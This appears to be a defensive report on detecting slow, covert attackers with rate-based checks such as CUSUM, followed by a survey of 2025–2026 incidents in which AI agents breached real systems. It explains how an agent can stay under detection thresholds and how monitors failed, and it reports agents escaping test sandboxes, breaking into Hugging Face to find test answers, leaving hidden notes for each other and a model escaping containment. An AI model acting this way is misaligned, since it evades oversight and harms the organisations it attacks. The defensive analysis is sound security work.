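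The average delay before CUSUM detects a change has a simple approximation, due to the statistician Gary Lorden:

delay ≈ ln γ / I

where γ is the average time between false alarms and I is the average information that each hour provides. The information measures how strongly an hour's count favours the explanation that an agent is present. For d extra actions on a normal rate of r, it is about d² / (2r).

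If an agent adds ten actions an hour to a base rate of 100, each hour provides 0.5 units of information. If the company accepts one false alarm every 8,760 hours (a year), ln γ is about 9.1 and the delay is about 18 hours. By then, the agent has added about 180 actions.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, which helps the defender. If each account produced one false alarm a year, a company that monitors 10,000 accounts would get 27 a day. To have only one a year across the whole company, it would need an average of 10,000 years between false alarms on each account. According to the formula, this would raise the delay from 18 hours to 37, so the company could remove 99.99% of the false alarms by waiting about twice as long.

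### When slowing down stops helping

The information depends on the square of d, so an agent that halves its extra activity roughly quadruples the delay before detection. Slowing from ten extra actions an hour to five raises the delay from 18 hours to 73 and doubles the number of extra actions the agent completes before detection, from about 180 to 360.

If this continued, a patient agent could do unlimited harm by working ever more slowly. It doesn't, because even a detector with nothing to detect raises a false alarm eventually. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out what happens when the adversary knows γ and chooses its rate accordingly. They used exact formulas for a continuous version of CUSUM. In terms of the example, these are

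γ = (2r / d²) · (eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2r / d²) · (e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

where h is the alarm level, measured in units of information. The first formula gives the alarm level for a chosen γ, and the second then gives the delay. For a normal rate of 100 and one false alarm a year, the results are:

| Extra actions per hour | Average time to an alarm | Total extra actions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 hours | 90 |
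| 10 | 15 hours | 150 |
| 5 | 2 days | 240 |
| 1 | 24 days | 580 |
| 0.35 | 86 days | 720 |
| 0.1 | 212 days | 510 |

The simple approximation therefore overstates the benefit of slowing down. The total peaks at about 720 extra actions, when the agent adds one roughly every three hours. The employee normally does that much work in about seven hours, but the agent needs nearly three months. An agent that wanted 500,000 customer records would get almost none of them, but 720 well-chosen records might be enough for a spy.

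Ramtin and colleagues found that the maximum harm grows with the square root of γ, the average time to a false alarm, so a company that wants a quarter as many false alarms must accept twice the maximum harm. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), they extended the analysis to data that arrive in steps, such as hourly counts. They call an adversary covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm, which means the detector takes about as long to find the adversary as to raise a false alarm.

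These totals are close to the best a defender can do, because each row assumes that the company has tuned its detector to that exact rate. A detector tuned to ten extra actions an hour subtracts 105 from its running total each hour. It would mostly miss an agent that adds one action an hour, because the total would still tend to fall by four an hour. The company could run several detectors with different settings, but each would add false alarms.

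The model also treats any alarm as the end of the attack. In practice, an analyst might look at an account with one extra action in every 300, find nothing odd and close the alert. That would reset the total to zero and restore the agent's full allowance.

### Limiting harm from an attacker who is never caught

Engineers who protect factories and power stations have studied an even stronger opponent who knows the detector completely and never triggers it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that the usual metrics are useless against this opponent because the detection rate is zero by definition, whatever alarm level the engineers choose.

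They propose a different measure, which compares the most damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time with the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same number of false alarms.

They used this measure to compare two kinds of test, both of which compare a sensor's reading with a predicted value. A "stateless" test raises an alarm if a single reading is too far off, so an attacker can falsify every reading by almost the full limit. A "stateful" test, such as CUSUM, adds up the errors over time. The attacker can push CUSUM's running total up to the alarm level once, but after that can add only the small allowance that the detector subtracts at each step.

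The same reasoning applies to an agent that controls everything an account does. Under a limit of 130 actions an hour, it could add nearly 30 every hour, or about 3,000 in 100 hours. Under the CUSUM rule with an alarm level of 80, it could add 80 once and five an hour after that, or about 580 in the same time. If the agent shares the account with an employee, it would have to leave a margin, because it can't predict exactly what the employee will do next.

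Urbina and colleagues tested the idea on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by falsifying its water-level sensor, which had to be off by 30 cm. With the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill a lot of water unless the engineers set the limit so low that false alarms were very frequent. With CUSUM, a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill. That is more than eight false alarms a day, and the estimate comes from only eight hours of normal operation, enough time for about three false alarms.

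In another experiment, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters, which happens below a pH of 5. This took less than three minutes against the simplest of three models of the plant and more than five against the most detailed one. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely, so the extra minutes are useful only if a person or another safeguard can act within them.

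A system can also limit harm by correcting itself. In a simulated power grid, an attacker secretly changed the output of equipment that keeps the frequency at 60 Hz. A controller that responds only to the current error left the frequency permanently wrong. One that also adds up past errors brought it back to 60 Hz, although the attack still disturbed it temporarily. A company that checks its payments against its invoices every night might benefit similarly, because it could reverse small wrong payments that no detector had noticed.

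Physical processes are much easier to predict than office work. The level of a tank depends on how much water flows in and out, but no equation predicts how many records an employee will open in a day. Even in a plant, an attacker who controls every sensor and pump can do anything while reporting normal readings. An agent that writes its own activity log could do the same, so the activity counts need to come from a source it can't change.

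### Finding slow attacks by pooling many sources

Every bound so far applies to one account or one stream of data, and an attacker with many sources can multiply it. Password guessers have done this for years. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. Many servers ban an address after several failures, but few of these addresses failed often enough to be banned. The Hail Mary Cloud, one such network of hijacked computers, kept breaking into Linux machines for several years, according to *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013).

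Defenders can respond by combining activity from the different sources. Javed and Paxson did this in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), using eight years of SSH login records from the Berkeley laboratory where Javed later studied travel checks. SSH is a common program for logging in to a computer remotely.

They first removed the easy cases, which were machines that failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour and never succeeded. Attackers can stay under such a limit by using more machines. A thousand machines making 19 guesses each per hour would still make 19,000 guesses an hour against a single server.

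Javed and Paxson then ignored where logins came from. They grouped login attempts across the whole laboratory into sets of 100, counted the failures in each set and fed the counts into a CUSUM detector. Honest users failed about seven times per 100 attempts, with a standard deviation of 4.2. It would be only about 2.6 if failures were independent, but they cluster, partly because someone who has forgotten a password tends to fail several times in a row.

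They tuned the detector to notice ten extra failures per 100 logins. With about 500 logins a day, this limited attackers to an average of about 45 undetected guesses a day across the laboratory, however many machines they used. The choice of alarm level shows how cheaply CUSUM can reduce false alarms:

| Alarm level | Groups of logins between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Groups needed to detect an attack | Time to detect it |
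|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 1 month | 3 | 14 hours |
| 20 | 3,720 | 2 years | 5 | 1 day |
| 30 | 99,548 | 55 years | 7 | 1.4 days |

Each step makes false alarms about 26 times rarer and delays detection by less than half a day. Javed and Paxson chose a level of 20. They expected 16 false alarms in eight years, but at five groups a day their figures give only about four. When they ran the detector on records without the likely attackers and scripts, it raised 12 false alarms. The model's estimate of four was therefore too low, perhaps because the rate of honest mistakes changed from year to year.

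On the full records, the system flagged 99 periods as attacks, nine of them wrongly. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns that used 9,306 machines in total. In one campaign in 2009, 1,734 machines each averaged fewer than six attempts an hour. Another used only usernames that existed at the laboratory, so the attackers had evidently chosen their target. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of these break-ins.

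A precision of 91% is much higher than that of any travel check at the same laboratory, but the tasks were very different. Attacks on SSH servers are constant, so the base rate was high. After each alarm, the researchers also had to work out which machines took part, and they did much of this by hand. They looked for machines that tried the same servers or usernames, which is a weaker clue than the matching times that reveal synchronised accounts. A simpler detector that tracked each outside machine's activity across the whole laboratory could also have found many of the campaigns. Nobody knows how many attacks stayed below 45 guesses a day.

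Pooling could expose a group of slow agents in the same way. Suppose agents in 1,000 of a company's accounts each add one action an hour to their account's usual 100. A detector monitoring a single account would take 24 days on average to notice. Together, the accounts normally perform 100,000 actions an hour with a standard deviation of about 316, so the 1,000 extra actions would put the total about three standard deviations above normal in the first hour.

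That calculation assumes the accounts vary independently. In a real company, they all get busier on Monday mornings and at the end of the quarter, and a 1% rise in everyone's work would look exactly like the agents' activity. Failed logins were a better signal because they make up nearly everything a password guesser produces and are rare among honest users. But an agent that copies records leaves successful, ordinary-looking actions.

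Pooling counts across agents can also hide a single misbehaving agent, such as the one out of 300 invoice agents that a thief took over, so a company needs both pooled and per-agent counts.

Some researchers have tried to link slow sources by something other than their rate. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiütte, Griffioen and Doerr reason that an attacker who spreads password guessing over many machines will probably run the same software on all of them, to save effort and money. A defender who can recognise the software can group the machines. This may work for agents too, because an agent that waits an hour between tasks may still type each word at the speed of its automation software, unless it also imitates human input.

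## Have timing checks caught real AI agents, and soon enough?

Companies have caught AI agents breaking into real systems, but in the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 they mostly relied on signs other than timing. Investigators used timing afterwards to work out whether a person or a program had been acting. The closest to a success was an alert about network scanning at OpenAI in June 2026, two weeks before the agents broke into another company, but the staff on call let the agents continue. Faster checks would not have helped in that case, because most of the delay came after the alert.

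### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful.

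The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or trying a stolen password, and handed them to several Claude instances. Each task looked legitimate by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. No person could keep up even the lower rate by hand, but it requires far fewer agents than the original figure would. Ten agent instances, each acting once every three seconds, would make about three requests a second.

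Anthropic used this tempo as evidence that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, then a person reviewed and approved it in two to ten minutes. Anthropic also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. The tempo is strong evidence that software carried out the individual steps, but weaker evidence for the exact share, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the work done by Claude and by people.

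Anthropic's report attributes detection of the campaign to "the sustained nature of the attack", not to its speed, and doesn't give the measure used or how long detection took. The measure could have been a running total like CUSUM, but it could also have been repeated hits from a filter on the content of requests. High speed alone would have been a poor alarm, because Anthropic's own logs already identify Claude Code as an agent, and agents are expected to be fast.

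Anthropic spent the next ten days banning accounts as it identified them, but doesn't say how it linked them. Facebook's method of grouping accounts that act at similar times could in principle help, though similar timing is a weak signal for declared agents. Anthropic says it is developing new ways to investigate large, distributed operations.

Outside experts had doubts about the report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that the report contains no indicators of compromise, the technical details (such as attacking computers' addresses) that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. Murray also noted the low success rate and wrote that many in the industry found the AI's actual role unclear. The security blog mbgsec (2025) called the attack noisy and asked why Chinese hackers who wanted secrecy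 would choose Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models. These objections don't show that the tempo figures are wrong, but without network records, nobody outside Anthropic can check them or test whether a timing rule at one of the targets would have fired.

### A decoy server that timed its visitors

The target of an attack has a harder time detecting agents than Anthropic does, because it sees only commands arriving from an unknown computer. Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tried to detect agents from that position. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes their honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server that attracts attackers and records what they do.

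They expected visits from ordinary bots, people and AI agents. To separate agents from ordinary bots, they hid instructions in the text that the server displayed. One instruction described a secret command that had to include the name of the first US president. A simple script would ignore this, but an agent might type the command with "Washington" in it.

A person could also answer as an agent would, so Reworr and Volkov measured how long each visitor took to respond. In their own tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer.

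In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and only eight possible AI agents. One followed a hidden instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person, though it could have been a slow agent.

Most of the ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed distinguished agents from people but not from ordinary bots. A rule based on speed alone would have flagged most of the traffic. The time limit became useful only after the hidden instructions had filtered out the ordinary bots.

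The limit also depends on the model and the task. The browsing agents that Akamai observed often paused for two to three seconds between mouse actions, so they would have looked too slow to be agents.

The count of eight could be too low, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have passed for an ordinary bot. This is probably a bigger problem now. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that hidden instructions are unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. They also warn that such an instruction immediately reveals to the attacker that the server is a trap.

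### Identifying an agent by how long it waits

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that work without hidden instructions. An attacker finds something worth stealing, such as login keys, but must first complete steps that an ordinary business system might require. For example, the attacker may have to write a record of a planned change, and the wording helps identify the language model. Other steps, two of which use timing, help identify the automation software around the model, often called a harness.

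The first measures how long the software waits when the decoy accepts a request but doesn't answer. Automation programs have different limits on how long a command may run, so when the connection closes, its timing rules out some of them. Some programs let the model continue while the command runs, so new requests arrive while the first is still open.

The second measures whether requests overlap. When a model's output calls for three files in one step, some programs request them all at once, while others wait for each answer before sending the next request.

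Another test checks for altered keys rather than timing. Some programs hide passwords and keys from the model. Hermes Agent, for instance, keeps only the first six and last four characters of a key. If the decoy supplies a full key and the visitor tries to log in with a shortened one, the defender knows that something altered the key in between.

Each test leaves a set of possible programs, and the answer is whichever program appears in every set. In an experiment with four automation programs, this method identified the right one in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing. But the researchers already knew that every visitor was an agent. Ordinary scripts have time limits too, so these tests are better for identifying which agent has broken in than for detecting whether the intruder is an agent. An operator could also change the time limit, although most probably wouldn't think of it.

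The decoys also prompted each visitor to name its model. In a quarter of the runs, the agent gave both its true name and a false one. One agent running on the model Grok 4.6 gave its real name once, then four other names within the next 0.4 seconds. Those claims contradict each other however fast the agent normally works. As with impossible travel, the contradiction doesn't show which claim is false. Pasquini and colleagues therefore took the first valid name that wasn't on a list of names agents commonly borrow, which was correct in 89% of runs.

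### How Anthropic found its 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their own models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The companies had started these agents themselves, so checks based on human limits were no use for detecting them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three Claude cases. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers to find a piece of hidden information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems.

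Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, not through an alert. It started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and had found all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts came from these incidents.

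These searches looked at the transcripts' contents rather than at timing, but the first stage was close to an impossible-event check. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, so a connection to a public address would contradict their design. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a live check on network traffic could have raised an alert at the first such connection. It would probably also have been more precise than the later scan, because a transcript can mention a public address without anything connecting to it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

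One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, made its own plausibility check and got it wrong. The systems around it gave the year as 2026, and it took this as proof that the environment was staged. The date conflicted with the model's assumption because that assumption was false.

When Anthropic later tested its monitoring tools on the incidents, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. A check on network connections doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings.

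The check only works if the agent has no permission to connect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a connection to a public address was not an impossible event. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached a real organisation during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

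### Alerts that didn't stop OpenAI's agents

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They could get software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, and many of them shared one credential for it. By May, agents in training runs had discovered they could leave each other notes in Artifactory. On June 26, agents taking the test used a flaw in the service to gain administrator access.

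OpenAI lists three alerts from the following weeks:

| Date | What set off the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Artifactory had failed under heavy agent activity | Staff found the break-in, took the service offline and fixed the flaw |
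| July 19 | Unusual requests involving system identities | Staff stopped the active tests and, a day later, linked them to Hugging Face |

Timing may have played a part in the first alert, because security tools often recognise a port sweep by counting connections within a short period. The second alert accidentally served as a rate alarm, because the agents had made more requests than the service could handle, though they had not exceeded any limit OpenAI had chosen.

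OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7. The next day the agents used a new flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the shared notes in May, and responders had come across them after the June 27 alert, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about them in early July.

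The shared credential probably made the agents harder to follow. If each agent had used its own, the log could have shown which of them scanned the network and which became an administrator. Separate credentials would not have revealed the notes, because the agents were allowed to use Artifactory.

OpenAI did not recognise its own agents when Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 20 it got in touch again about credentials its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. This was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

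### What the Hugging Face logs contained

Hugging Face also had alerts before it responded. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system uses a language model to sort alerts, and the link between several of them revealed the break-in. But Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the detection did not get people's attention. The company's defences had blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, and nobody had followed up on the blocked attempts.

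Two accounts help to explain why. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that each early probe was too weak a signal to be passed on to a person. Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* describes a briefing at which the team said its systems had raised alerts but given them the wrong severity. Legitimate use of agents on the platform also resembles an attack, so unusual activity was weaker evidence of one than it would be at a company with less such use.

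The attack's speed would have stood out less than its total number of actions suggests. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for July 11, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds. A person could work at that pace for a while, but not for 24 hours. A daily limit would therefore have been a better tripwire than a per-minute limit, although the average hides faster bursts. Some of the actions took place on an outside server, where Hugging Face could not have counted them at the time.

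Regular timing was easier to find. The agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. An entropy test that needs 100 messages would have had enough data in a little over eight minutes. But ordinary server software often checks for work on a timer too, so a general alert for regular timing would probably have flagged many harmless programs.

The most useful clue was where the agents used stolen credentials. One credential was a key for adding machines to the company's private network. Tailscale (2026), which makes the network software, reports that an agent copied the key to outside servers and used it to add 181 machines over several days. Kaspersky reports that no alert followed.

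A rule tying each key to one machine would not have worked here, because Hugging Face had made this key reusable and used it to add automated test machines. A list of permitted hosts could have exposed the first outside machine. Kaspersky recommends a similar check for an internal computer's credentials appearing on an external one, and considers it easy to write and unlikely to raise many false alarms. Amazon applies much the same rule to its servers.

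### Seconds to do harm, days to respond

The time between the first harmful act and an effective response varied enormously:

| Case | How quickly the agent acted | How long the response took |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through the Marimo notebook program, 2026 | 12 requests for stored secrets in 22 seconds | Too long for any control that needed a person's review |
| Claude's malicious software package | 15 systems ran it within about an hour | PyPI, the public package library, removed it automatically after about an hour |
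| Hugging Face | From one machine to control of several clusters in under 13 hours | Staff cut off network access about 40 hours after the agent got its most powerful credential |
| OpenAI's Artifactory service | Administrator access on June 26 | Alert after a day, service offline after nine days |
| Claude incident of January 2026 | One run, within the range of 10 to 34 hours | Anthropic found it about seven months later |

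The Marimo attack, described by zerohunt, was over in less than an hour, which shows how little time a defender may have. The 12 requests came from 11 different addresses in 22 seconds. A limit on requests per address would have counted only one or two from each, and the overall rate of about one every two seconds isn't impossible for a person. If the requests used a single credential, its use from 11 addresses in that time would have been a much better sign than the rate. Amazon's log recorded all 12 requests, but an analyst who read it the next day would have been too late. Any check that runs after the event, as both of Microsoft's travel detections do, has the same problem.

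The time an agent has to do harm is the sum of three delays:

time to harm = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

At OpenAI in June, detection took about a day, and the decision to shut down the service took another eight. At Hugging Face, the busiest day of the attack was a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. This change would have helped greatly against a break-in that took 13 hours to spread, but not against one that took 22 seconds.

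OpenAI has worked on the third delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes its new controls. One stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In that time, an agent could make about 100 more requests at three a second, or take three more actions at the average pace of the busiest day at Hugging Face. But the 35 seconds begin with the order, and nobody gave one on June 27, so the system would have made no difference that day.

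OpenAI also stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so there is no delay while someone decides whether to act. Automatic stops are easier to justify in a sealed research environment than for human logins. A sealed environment should have few legitimate connections, and a mistaken stop mostly wastes computing time. With human logins, nearly all alerts are false and each block locks somebody out.

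An automatic stop can still fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and the kill switch did not work. The 35-second figure dates from after that failure. Constant monitoring also adds about 20% to computing costs during development, according to eWeek.

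A monitor that checks each action before it happens doesn't have to be faster than the agent. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its first three incidents. But it tested them on cases it already knew about, so they may do worse on a new kind of attack.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. PyPI's automatic removal of Claude's package was the fastest effective response in any of these cases, but 15 systems had already run the package. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude had collected the company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems.
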